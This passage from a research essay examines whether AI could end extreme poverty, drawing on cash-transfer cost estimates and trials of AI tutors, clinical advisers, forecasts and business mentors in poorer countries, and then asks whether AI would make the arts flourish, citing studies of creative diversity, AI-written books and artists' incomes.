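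UNDP reaches a similar conclusion about inequality from current AI use. *The Next Great Divergence* reports that two in three people use AI in some rich countries, but close to 5% do in many low-income countries. UNDP fears that AI could end some fifty years in which poorer countries narrowed the gap with richer ones. In *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), it also says AI could add about 2 percentage points to yearly growth in Asia and the Pacific, several times the IMF's estimate for the region. But most of the world's poorest people live in Africa, and many of them farm. Schellekens puts the productivity gain from AI at 3–5% in finance and under 1% in agriculture.

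### Technology that spreads by itself

Mobile phones reached most of sub-Saharan Africa without much help from charities, because companies could profit from selling them. One mast serves thousands of customers, who can buy a few minutes of calls at a time and use second-hand handsets. Amodei hopes that better building materials, transport drones and energy technology will spread the same way.

Kenya's M-Pesa, a service for sending and saving money by phone, shows how much a commercial product can help poor people. Cerutti and colleagues describe how it reached rural people who had never had a bank branch nearby. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that it had lifted about 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty. That is an excellent result for a product that pays for itself, but the other households either were not poor to begin with or needed more than M-Pesa to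 escape poverty.

AI on phones may spread even faster, since the phones are already there. According to UNDP, AI reached 1.2 billion users within three years, and nearly 70% of them are in developing countries, a group that includes China and India. A poor country doesn't need its own chips to use a chatbot. Free models that anybody can download, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also make it harder for a foreign supplier to cut a country off. But users still need electricity, a data connection and a model that works in their language. South Asian women are up to 40% less likely than men to own a smartphone, according to UNDP. Field trials are needed to test whether AI teachers, doctors and farm advisers improve lives once people have them.

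Markets also do little for people who have almost nothing to spend. The inventions that would help them most may be those they can benefit from without buying anything or going to a clinic. Amodei gives the example of mosquitoes infected with a bacterium that stops them from carrying disease. These mosquitoes pass the bacterium on to others, so a few releases could protect people whom no health worker visits. Somebody still has to pay for the releases, and governments have to permit them.

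### What it would cost to pay people directly

The third route takes the least technology. In its simplest form, the cost of ending extreme poverty is:

yearly cost = people below the line × average daily shortfall × 365

Inter Press Service puts the number of people below the poverty line in 2025 at 808 million. If their average shortfall is $1 a day, which is only an assumption, raising them all to the line would cost about $295 billion a year in dollars adjusted for local prices. That is about 0.15% of world output measured the same way.

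This would be enough only if governments knew everyone's income and paid each person exactly what they lacked. In practice, governments have to guess from things they can see, such as the size of a household or the material of its roof, so they miss some poor people and pay some people who don't need the money. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) works out the cheapest way to pay people under these conditions, using household surveys from 23 countries that are home to half the world's poor. Cutting the poverty rate there from 12% to 1% would cost $170 billion a year. That is 5.5 times the total shortfall in poor people's incomes, but only 19% of the cost of a basic income for everyone.

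Extending the payments to the whole world would cost about 0.3% of global GDP. Stanford's Graduate School of Business puts this at $318 billion a year, a seventh of what the world spends on alcoholic drinks. The estimate uses the older poverty line of $2.15 a day, as Acts Social reports, so reaching $3 would cost more. The payments would also have to continue until people earned enough without them. UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute, points out that about a billion people would probably still live just above the line.

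AI could improve the guesses. Togo did this during the pandemic by using machine learning on satellite images and phone records to decide who should get emergency cash. If better predictions cut the cost in the 23 countries from 5.5 to 3 times the shortfall, the bill would fall from $170 billion to about $93 billion.

AI would also make it easier to fund an end to extreme poverty. In the IMF's low case, AI raises world output by 1.3% after ten years, or roughly $1.4 trillion a year. Ending extreme poverty, as measured by the older poverty line, would cost less than a quarter of that gain. In the high case, it would cost about 8% of the gain.

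### Why money has not been enough

But the world could already afford this. Rich countries gave about $212 billion in official aid in 2024, two-thirds of the $318 billion. Much of that aid pays for other things, such as vaccines, roads and refugees. In 2025, the United States dismantled its aid agency and several European countries announced cuts.

In 1970 the United Nations set a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid. On average they gave about a third of one per cent then and about the same share in 2024, although they had become more than twice as rich per person. This is strong evidence that growth alone does not lead rich countries to give a larger share of their income. Meeting the target in 2024 would have raised aid to about $450 billion. Brookings' *End of extreme poverty* describes the missing sum as negligible and says the world has chosen not to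 provide it.

*Shortfall of domestic resources to eradicate extreme poverty by 2030* (2024) cites earlier research which found that countries with less than about $2,000 of GDP per head, adjusted for prices, could not end extreme poverty themselves even by taxing half of all income above $10 a day. Elsewhere, such a tax would eliminate 52% of the world's extreme poverty, but it would be very unpopular because it would fall on people who are far from wealthy. According to UNU-WIDER, about half of the extremely poor live in countries where aid is a relatively small part of national income, so their own government's decisions matter more than a foreign donor's.

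Even generous aid can be hard to deliver, because many of the poorest people have no identity papers, bank account or reliable phone signal. The World Bank estimated in 2025 that 421 million people in extreme poverty, roughly half the world total, live in countries affected by conflict or instability. Armed groups there can steal aid money or tax whoever receives it. The polio vaccine is cheap and works well, yet the wild virus survives in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where fighting and mistrust have kept vaccinators away from some children. Better logistics would help a little, but an AI can't negotiate safe passage if the local commander refuses to talk.

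Weak states cause a less visible form of the same problem. If officials add invented names to a list of recipients, part of the budget is lost. Software can catch duplicate names, and when people are paid directly through their phones, fewer people handle the money along the way. AI could probably help with this obstacle sooner than with the others, provided that the government wants the fraud to stop.

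### Proposals to share the profits

The winners from AI might be a handful of companies in one or two countries. When someone loses a job to automation, a government can tax the winners and compensate the loser if both are in its jurisdiction. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that nobody has this power across borders, and that governments care mainly about their own citizens.

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed a windfall clause to get around this. An AI company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous, for instance more than 1% of world output, or around $1 trillion a year. No company has come close to that level, and because nobody expects to reach it, the promise costs almost nothing when it is made. If a clause took 20% of all profits above that level, a company that earned 2% of world output would owe about $210 billion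 a year, as much as all official aid in 2024.

A signed clause could be legally binding, but no leading AI company is known to have signed one. Such a promise can also change before it pays out, as OpenAI's did. In 2019 the company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with everything above that going to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it removed the cap and instead gave the non-profit a stake of about 26%. The stake is valuable, and the non-profit plans to spend money on health, among other things, but nothing obliges it to spend any on the world's poorest people.

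Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies offer other countries access to powerful AI in return for supporting its strategy. This would give rich countries a selfish reason to share the benefits, which may make the plan more realistic than charity. But people in countries that refused the offer, or whose support the coalition didn't seek, would get nothing from it.

Unlike promises, taxes are binding on companies. Korinek and Stiglitz want countries to be able to tax digital transactions within their borders, so that Kenya could collect revenue when Kenyans pay for an American AI service. They also want a worldwide minimum tax on capital. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15% minimum tax for large multinationals. In January 2026, negotiators exempted US-based multinationals from the tax's main provisions. Most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States.

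## What have trials of AI in classrooms, clinics and farming shown?

In small trials in poorer countries, AI tutors have raised test scores, and in Kenya an AI adviser has helped clinicians make fewer mistakes. Researchers have not yet shown that the adviser makes patients healthier. Good monsoon forecasts have changed what Indian farmers plant. In Kenya, AI business advice helped stronger businesses and hurt weaker ones. Most of these tools are cheap, but none of the trials tested whether the tools lift people out of extreme poverty.

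### Tutoring in Nigeria and Ghana

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of after-school English sessions for pupils aged about 15 at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. A lottery gave places to 657 of the 1,328 pupils who wanted to join, and the other 671 had only their usual lessons. Pupils with places could attend up to twelve 90-minute sessions, where they worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. They used prompts that told it to teach rather than give answers, and teachers kept them on task.

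Education researchers usually report results in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average:

effect size = (average score with the programme − average score without it) / standard deviation of scores

The effect on English was about 0.24 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move a pupil from the middle of the comparison group to ahead of about 59% of it. On the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year's material, the effect was 0.21. Both results are good compared with the typical education trial in poorer countries, which finds an effect of about 0.10.

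De Simone and colleagues equate the six-week gain in English with 1.5 years of ordinary schooling. The equivalent is so high largely because pupils learn little in an ordinary year, about 0.16 standard deviations by the same conversion. They also predict that a full school year of sessions would bring gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. The upper figure would put the middle pupil ahead of nearly 99% of the comparison group. It assumes that pupils learn as much in the hundredth hour as in the tenth, which is hard to believe.

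Only 64% of the pupils with a place and 50% of those without one took the final test. De Simone and colleagues report that the effect stays positive after they adjust for this, but so much dropout makes its size uncertain. Excluding one large school also reduced the effect on the whole test, which included questions about AI and computers, from 0.31 to 0.16. World Bank staff later confirmed that the data and code reproduce the published results, according to the *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025). That makes calculation errors unlikely but does not reduce the uncertainty caused by dropout.

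The programme combined a chatbot, a teacher and up to 18 extra hours of English, and the trial could not separate their effects. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the teachers' time explains much, because human tutoring tends to achieve little in large groups. They suggest that a future trial include pupils who get one-to-one tutoring from a teacher without the chatbot. The programme cost about $48 per pupil, and adding one more pupil would have cost about $9.

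Rori is a maths tutor on WhatsApp that works on basic phones with slow connections. In *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) compared 477 pupils at 11 schools in Ghana between February and August 2023. At five of the schools, pupils used Rori for an hour of study time a week. They improved by 5.1 questions on a 35-question test, compared with 2.1 at the other six schools. The effect size was 0.36, and the extra cost was about $5 per pupil.

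Henkel and colleagues assigned whole schools at random but analysed the results as if they had assigned each pupil separately. This matters because one excellent teacher can raise the scores of many pupils. If a tenth of the variation in progress came from differences between schools, the 477 pupils would give only as much information as about 90 independent ones. The margin of error would more than double, and a seemingly overwhelming result would become borderline. A quarter of the pupils also missed the final test.

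Rising Academies created Rori and also runs the 11 schools, so the trial needs repeating in other schools. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run trials of anti-poverty programmes, describes plans for a pilot in 24 schools, some of them government-run, in *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in low-resource settings*. It also lists a proposal for a full-scale trial, *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts*.

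A longer trial in a rich country found a much smaller effect. *One Click Away* (2026) describes the two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils used it in remedial maths sessions that were already part of their school day.

| Trial | Extra time on the subject | Effect size | Middle pupil moves ahead of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, English | Up to 18 hours in six weeks | 0.24 | 59% |
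| Ghana, maths | One hour a week | 0.36 | 64% |
| Tennessee, maths | None | 0.06–0.08 per school year | 52–53% |

Extra study time could explain much of the difference. The Tennessee pupils may also have had better teaching to begin with, which would leave less for a chatbot to add.

Some AI tutoring harms learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey, some of whom practised maths with a plain GPT-4 chatbot. On a later test without the chatbot, these pupils scored 17% worse than pupils who had never used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem.

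### Fewer mistakes, but no clear gain in health

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship, rather than a doctor. Penda's AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit, then shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the officer may open, or red for a warning the officer must read before continuing. Officers can overrule red warnings.

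In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool reviewed the notes from 5,666 of those visits. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

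The AI made little difference to how patients felt. When Penda phoned them about eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other patients said they were not feeling better, a gap that chance could easily explain. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, chose the reviewing doctors and took part in the analysis.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a more independent trial. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and phoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visit. Kenyan family doctors then judged whether the treatment had failed, for example because the patient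 had come back with the same symptoms.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the comparison group. But the mix of clinics and officers differed between the groups. After adjusting for this, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool led to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. A small benefit is therefore more likely than not, but the trial did not confirm it.

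Agweyu and colleagues planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures. Because 98% of the comparison patients did well, even a perfect adviser could have prevented failure in only about one patient in fifty. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

Many errors also have no effect on a patient's recovery. An unnecessary antibiotic, for example, is a mistake even if the infection clears up on schedule. Other benefits, such as preventing strokes by treating high blood pressure, would take longer than 14 days to appear. But the tool made no clear difference to how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure. They newly diagnosed it in 4.7% of the adults they assessed with the tool and 5.5% of those they assessed without it.

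The tool did improve the officers' notes. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were much more likely to approve the diagnosis and treatment plan if the officer had used AI. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. The University of Birmingham, which helped to run the trial, announced it as *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. That is a fair summary if it isn't read as a claim that patients' health improved.

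The tool may still matter a great deal in rare cases. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits it with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. Such cases are too rare to count reliably in a trial of this size.

The tool's use of GPT-4o cost about 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. These figures leave out the cost of software, computers and training. Penda's clinics are urban and closely supervised. Weaker clinics might have more mistakes for the tool to prevent, but they would first need electronic records.

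### Monsoon forecasts

Indian farmers have to prepare their fields and buy seed before they know when the monsoon will come. Early rain allows a long season for valuable crops such as cotton, while late rain favours cheaper food crops. In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) tested whether a forecast would help. They randomly assigned 250 villages in Telangana, in southern India, to receive a forecast of the monsoon's start at least a month ahead, crop insurance, or neither. The forecast came from a German climate institute and did not use the newer AI weather models.

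About a third of the farmers had expected the rain too early, so the forecast was bad news for them. They planted 22% less land and bought 30% less fertiliser than similar farmers without a forecast. Their harvests and farming profits fell, but more of them ran other businesses, and they halved their debts. Their net savings rose by more than $560, over a tenth of their income.

Another third had expected the rain too late. They planted 15% more land, spent about a third more and harvested 22% more, but on average their profits did not clearly rise. The forecast's clearest benefit was therefore that it stopped farmers from spending money they would not earn back that season. Insurance instead encouraged the over-optimistic farmers to invest more. The trial covered one season with an average monsoon, so the effects could differ in other years.

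In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts to 38 million farmers. Researchers had compared forecasting models to help the ministry choose one, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*. Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-Powered Weather Forecasting for 38 Million Indian Farmers* (2025) describes how the non-profit designed the messages and tested them with farmers before they went out in 13 states. According to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), the forecasts correctly predicted a weeks-long pause in the monsoon's advance. Warning of a pause is useful because farmers who sow after the first rain can lose their seed in a dry spell.

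These accounts show how many farmers the programme reached and how accurate its forecasts were, but not how it affected incomes. In a government phone survey in two states, roughly a third to a half of farmers said they had changed their planting plans, but some may have said so to please the caller. Multiplying the Telangana savings by 38 million would not give a reliable estimate of the total benefit, because the farmers there heard the forecast from researchers who visited them, while those in 2025 got a message on their phones. Also, if millions of farmers plant more cotton after the same forecast, the price of cotton will probably fall.

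### Business advice and emergency cash

Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya either a GPT-4 mentor on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. Over five months, the mentor's average effect on revenue and profit was close to zero. But owners whose businesses were already doing well did about 15% better with the AI, while those whose businesses were doing badly did about 8% worse. One explanation is that the struggling owners asked for help with harder problems. A struggling shopkeeper who follows a chatbot's advice to cut prices and advertise may lose money she needs. In Nigeria, too, pupils who already did well gained the most from AI tutoring.

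Machine learning can also help poor people who never use it. Togo used it to target pandemic cash payments, identifying the poorest districts from satellite images and the poorest phone users in those districts from their calling patterns. Emily Aiken and colleagues calculated in 2022 that this system wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered. A complete register of households would have been more accurate, but Togo did not have one. The system could not identify people without phones, and these figures measure who was chosen, not how much the money helped them.

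### When people can use the advice

All the phone and computer tools in these trials needed a connection, and some needed a very good one. Power cuts and internet failures interrupted the sessions in Nigeria. At Penda, the warnings came too slowly to be useful until engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

Researchers have done less testing of AI tools in languages other than English. The Nigerian pupils were studying English, and Kenyan clinicians write their notes in it. Good results in either place are therefore weak evidence that an AI tutor would help a child who speaks only Hausa, or that written advice would help a farmer who cannot read.

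People also need a reason to trust the tool. In the first month of Penda's own study, clinicians with AI Consult left nearly as many serious problems uncorrected as those without it. Clinicians began to correct more after Penda appointed colleagues as coaches and showed them how they compared with their peers. The later trial added no such incentives. Officers fully followed only about 20% of the red warnings that experts reviewed, although the experts considered 92% of those warnings safe and appropriate. The experts judged another 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so officers still need to be able to recognise bad advice.

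Good advice is useless to someone who cannot afford to follow it. Planting less costs a farmer nothing up front, but planting more takes seed, fertiliser and labour. A warning to order a blood test helps only if the patient can pay for the test. The infant Njeri referred may need heart surgery, which is expensive.

### From better advice to $3 a day

A useful comparison is with programmes that typically give a very poor household something that can earn money, such as a cow, along with training, regular visits from a coach and some money for food. In 2015 Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported on trials with about 10,500 households in six countries. A year after the support ended, households in the programme consumed about 5% more than similar households outside it. In Bangladesh, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues found that women in such a programme earned 21% more after four years.

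This table applies the gains from each trial to the whole income of somebody living on $2 a day, which is generous to programmes that raise only part of it:

| Programme | Gain | $2.00 a day becomes |
|---|---|---|
| AI mentor, stronger Kenyan businesses | 15% | $2.30 |
| AI mentor, weaker Kenyan businesses | −8% | $1.84 |
| AI tutoring in Nigeria, projected wages | 14% | $2.28 |
| Assets and training, six countries | 5% | $2.10 |
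| Assets and training, Bangladesh | 21% | $2.42 |

A 14% rise would take a person from $2.70 to about $3.08, just above the $3 line, but none of these gains would lift someone from $2 to $3. Cheap tools could therefore lift many people who are just below the line above it, but the poorest would remain below it.

The Nigerian figure is the least certain in the table, because nobody has measured the pupils' wages. De Simone and colleagues estimate wages from the test scores, using data on skills and pay in Kenya, and assume that the gain lasts for a 40-year career. On those assumptions, the programme returns 161 to 260 times its cost. The return would be lower if pupils forgot what they learned or found no job that paid more for it.

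Cash has a more certain effect. An extra $1 a day takes someone from $2 to $3 a day for as long as the payments last, at a cost of $365 a year. Researchers found that one-off grants of about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in western Kenya added roughly $2.50 to the local economy for every dollar given. Later research found that infant deaths in these households had fallen by nearly half. The Penda trials found no comparable health gain, although they studied patients who had already reached a clinic.

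The same $365 would pay for about seven pupils in the Nigerian programme. If just one of them later earned an extra $1 a day for a year, that would equal the cost of tutoring all seven. The tutoring could therefore be an excellent investment even if most of the projected gain never appears. But the extra earnings would come years later and do little for people already too old for school.

AI could also make the more expensive programmes cheaper. If a programme of assets and training costs $1,500 per household, including $500 for coaching, and AI halves the coaching cost, the same budget would reach 20% more households. The Kenyan business trial is a reason for caution, since very poor households probably have more in common with the struggling businesses than with the successful ones. A cow or a cash grant would make it easier for these households to act on good advice, but researchers would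 still have to test whether an AI coach's advice is good.

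## Would the arts flourish?

AI can help an ordinary writer produce a better short story, and online shops already sell huge numbers of books made with it. But those stories tend to resemble one another, and the books sell worse on average than books without AI text. The hope that AI will make the arts flourish combines three claims: AI improves works of art, it lets more people make them, and the wealth it creates gives people time for art.

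AI might improve a work as a good editor does, by suggesting ideas and finding faults. That helps the arts as a whole only if the suggestions don't make everyone's work alike. AI might also bring in new artists by supplying skills that take years to learn, such as orchestrating a tune. This assumes that a lack of skill was holding people back and, if they want an audience, that others have time for their work. The claim that wealth would free people to make art is closest to the futures that Altman and Bostrom describe. If machines produce what people need, nobody has to wait tables to pay for a year of painting. This assumes that ordinary people get a share of the wealth and would choose to spend their free time making art.

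### Better stories that resemble one another

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some could ask GPT-4 for one short story idea, some could ask for up to five, and the rest had no AI. Another 600 people judged the stories before learning who had used AI. Writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher than those without AI for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which roughly meant how publishable the story was. The gains went mostly to people who had scored low on a creativity test, and the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

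The stories written with AI ideas were also more alike, by about a tenth of the range of similarity among the unaided stories. The effect is modest, but it means that readers get less variety when writers use AI, even though each writer does better with it.

Later results are mostly similar. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, finds that people working with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on creativity than people working alone, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse.

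Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, asked for explanations of why the stars might be disappearing one by one. One person suggested that the world is an illusion and its artist is erasing them, and another blamed aliens. Three of the AI's answers all involved dark matter drifting across the galaxy. Nguyen and colleagues measure diversity as the average difference between two works picked at random. If a share *x* of people use AI, then:

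diversity = (1 − *x*)² × *H* + *x*² × *A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × *D*

Here *H* is the average difference between two works made without AI, *A* is the average difference between two made with it, and *D* is the average difference between a work made with AI and one made without it. Suppose *H* and *D* are 0.5 and *A* is 0.2. Diversity falls from 0.5 to 0.497 when the first 10% of people adopt AI, and from 0.257 to 0.2 when the last 10% do. Early users can even add variety if *D* is larger than *H*, so a harmless start would be weak evidence of what happens once nearly everyone uses the same system.

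Much depends on whether people or AI supply the ideas. Dong and Yakura (2026) asked people to write metaphors in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. When AI suggested the metaphors, they were less varied as a collection. When people invented their own and AI only helped to explain them, the metaphors stayed about as varied as without AI, although the explanations became more similar in style. Dong and Yakura also told AI models to write as people with the same backgrounds as the real participants. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.3% of the diversity of people writing without AI.

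Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed stories along a chain of planners, writers, reviewers and revisers. Readers rated all-AI stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and all-human stories 4.35, but the human stories were far more diverse, scoring 0.53 for diversity compared with 0.19. When a person wrote only the plan, the AI's stories became more varied without losing creativity points. The AI was GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, so the exact scores matter less than the finding that a human plan still influenced the stories after several rounds of AI rewriting.

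These experiments probably overstate the problem for serious artists, who have strong reasons to be different. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, offered some participants a bonus for originality and others one for quality. Among people using AI to write product pitches, those rewarded for originality produced more varied work and kept less of the AI's text. A smaller trial with short stories had similar but inconclusive results. In both trials, AI users' work remained less varied than that of people writing alone. Developers and users can also reduce this sameness. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, brought the diversity of AI product ideas almost to the human level by combining several companies' models and varying the instructions.

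### When the audience doesn't know

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI with graduates of leading American creative writing programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. When the AI had only instructions and examples, the published odds imply that expert readers preferred the human passage for quality about three-quarters of the time. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, experts preferred the AI passage 58% of the time, and general readers 70%.

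*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar reversal using majority votes. Experts favoured the human text in 82.7% of comparisons before the extra training and in about 38% after it.

This is strong evidence that AI can write an attractive page, but much weaker evidence that it can write a good novel, which has to hold together for hundreds of pages. The task also rewarded imitation, and a model can imitate Han Kang only because she had already developed her style.

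Knowing whether a person or an AI composed a piece of music strongly affects how listeners judge it. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) describes an experiment by Zenieris in which listeners who didn't know the composer preferred AI music 66.7% of the time, while those who did know rated the human music 80% higher. Listeners can sometimes hear the difference, though. Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues found in *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) that listeners identified the AI song more reliably when the AI and human songs were similar, often by paying attention to the voice.

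People also find it hard to tell AI pictures from human ones. In 2024, about 11,000 readers of the blogger Scott Alexander tried to sort 50 pictures into human and AI art. The typical reader got 60% right, where guessing would give 50%. Alexander had left out AI pictures with obvious flaws, so the test covered AI art at its best.

### Three times as many books

Far more author names now appear on new books, though some people may be publishing under several. Amazon's monthly e-book releases rose from roughly 80,000–100,000 in 2020 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*. More than half of the 2025 releases contain AI text, according to Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026). The average new book now attracts fewer readers and lower ratings.

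Lower average quality doesn't necessarily hurt readers, who can ignore bad books if they can find the good ones. If the number of books triples, the 500th best may be better than before even though most of the additions are poor. An early version of the paper found that the top 100 releases each month in each category were no better than before, but the next thousand were. It estimated that the benefit readers get from the book market, beyond what they pay, could eventually rise by a quarter to a half. A later version put the gain at 7% in 2025, and the latest calls it modest.

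Music has a similar surplus. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer said it was receiving 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all new uploads. The AI tracks accounted for about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer judged up to 70% of those plays to be fraudulent.

A growing number of works can also offset the sameness seen in experiments, which compare equal numbers of works. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an image marketplace and found that generative AI increased the quality and variety of the images sold, but also crowded out images people made without it.

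### Can people still live by art?

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,419 mostly self-published novels on Amazon. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the titles and 12.1% of sales. From early 2023 to early 2026, the number of titles selling each quarter grew 19.2-fold but revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so the average title earned less than half as much. This exaggerates the fall, because the sample contains no books from before 2023 and the later quarters therefore include many ageing titles that would be selling less anyway.

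A fairer comparison covers only pre-orders and the first 90 days of sales. On that measure, revenue per title fell in six of eight genres between books published in 2023 and those published in 2025. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven genres and rose by 35% in the eighth, which covers fantasy and horror. The losses were largest where AI books were most common, which is consistent with AI books taking sales from other authors, but other changes in those genres may also have contributed. Reimers and Waldfogel find that authors who were active before the AI boom have kept up their output of books without AI, but those authors could still be earning less from their work.

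Commissions have fallen as well. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors in Britain, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, though people who had lost work may have been more likely to answer. Xiang Hui and colleagues found that writers' monthly earnings on the freelance website Upwork fell by about 5% in the months after ChatGPT came out. Both studies predate today's much better models.

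Amodei expects people to remain valuable while AI can do only 90% of a job, because they become much more productive at the other 10%. This may be less true for novelists, because readers won't have more time to read even if AI lets each novelist write ten books a year.

Artists have gone to court over the use of their work to train AI, but winning might not restore their incomes. Anthropic had downloaded at least seven million pirated books. In 2025 a judge ruled that training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that keeping a pirated library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. A novelist who has to share a single payment of about $3,000 with a publisher still needs another source of income.

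The more important legal question is whether authors can object to the competition itself. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, also in 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that a flood of AI books could count against a company that claims fair use, though the plaintiffs had not supplied the evidence. The Amazon figures are the kind of evidence he meant. If courts accept the argument, developers may have to buy licences, which could give authors a regular income. But licences would not stop AI books from competing with theirs, and copyright generally doesn't protect a style. In the 2025 experiment, further training a model on one author's works and generating the text cost a median of $81, about 0.3% of what the human writers would charge for a whole novel. The $81 doesn't include the work of turning raw AI text into a publishable book.

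Public money could replace some of the lost income. In 2022 Ireland began paying €325 a week to 2,000 artists chosen by lottery, and they spent several more hours a week on their art than similar artists who weren't paid. This supports the hope that wealth would free people to create, at least if they already want to. Free time alone may do less for everyone else, since Americans over 65, most of whom have retired, watch more than four hours of television a day on average.

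### Does effort matter if a machine could do better?

Even with money and time, people might see little point in writing a novel if a machine could write a better one in minutes, but Amodei thinks they would be mistaken. He points out that hardly anyone is the best in the world at anything, and that few people mind. He adds that hunter-gatherers might have thought life without hunting would be meaningless. In the future he describes, people could still spend years on a difficult project, as they do now when they try to become Hollywood actors or found companies.

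Those two examples are weaker than his own hobby of cycling up mountains. A cyclist needs no audience, but an actor wants viewers and a founder wants customers, and those viewers and customers may prefer what AI offers. His argument therefore works well for people who make things for pleasure, but less well for those who hope their work will matter to strangers.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom looks for purposes that a machine cannot take over. Some depend on who makes the effort. If a friend asks you to write a song for her wedding, a machine's song wouldn't fulfill her request, even if it were better. People could give one another many such purposes, and traditions could supply more. Games also require people to make the effort themselves. A golfer who carried the ball to the hole wouldn't be playing golf, and a poet could similarly treat working without AI as a rule of the activity. Still,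 some artists would find a self-imposed difficulty hollow, because they wanted to make something the world lacked.

Chess offers some reassurance. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs have improved enormously since. In the Elo system, which rates players by their results, a player's expected share of the points is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*gap*/400))

People still play and watch chess, although the best programs are much stronger than any human player. Chess.com passed 200 million registered accounts in 2025, and far more people watch Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, than watch the programs. Carlsen is rated about 2,840, and the best programs are above 3,600. A gap of 800 points would give him about one point in every hundred games, though the comparison is rough because the programs mostly play one another.

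Not every player was content with this. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, calling AI "an entity that cannot be defeated". Chess also has an advantage over art, because its rules forbid computer help and organisers look for cheats. None of the Amazon novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied had a disclosure about AI text. If audiences care about human effort, as the music experiment suggests, artists need a reliable way to prove it. Even then, someone who only wants background music for a shop may not care who made it.

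### What would count as an artistic advance

An artistic advance lets later artists do something they could not do before, or had not thought of doing, and people still value it when it is no longer new. Linear perspective, for example, gave painters a systematic way to show depth. By this standard, one strange book could advance the arts more than a million competent thrillers, which might not advance them at all.

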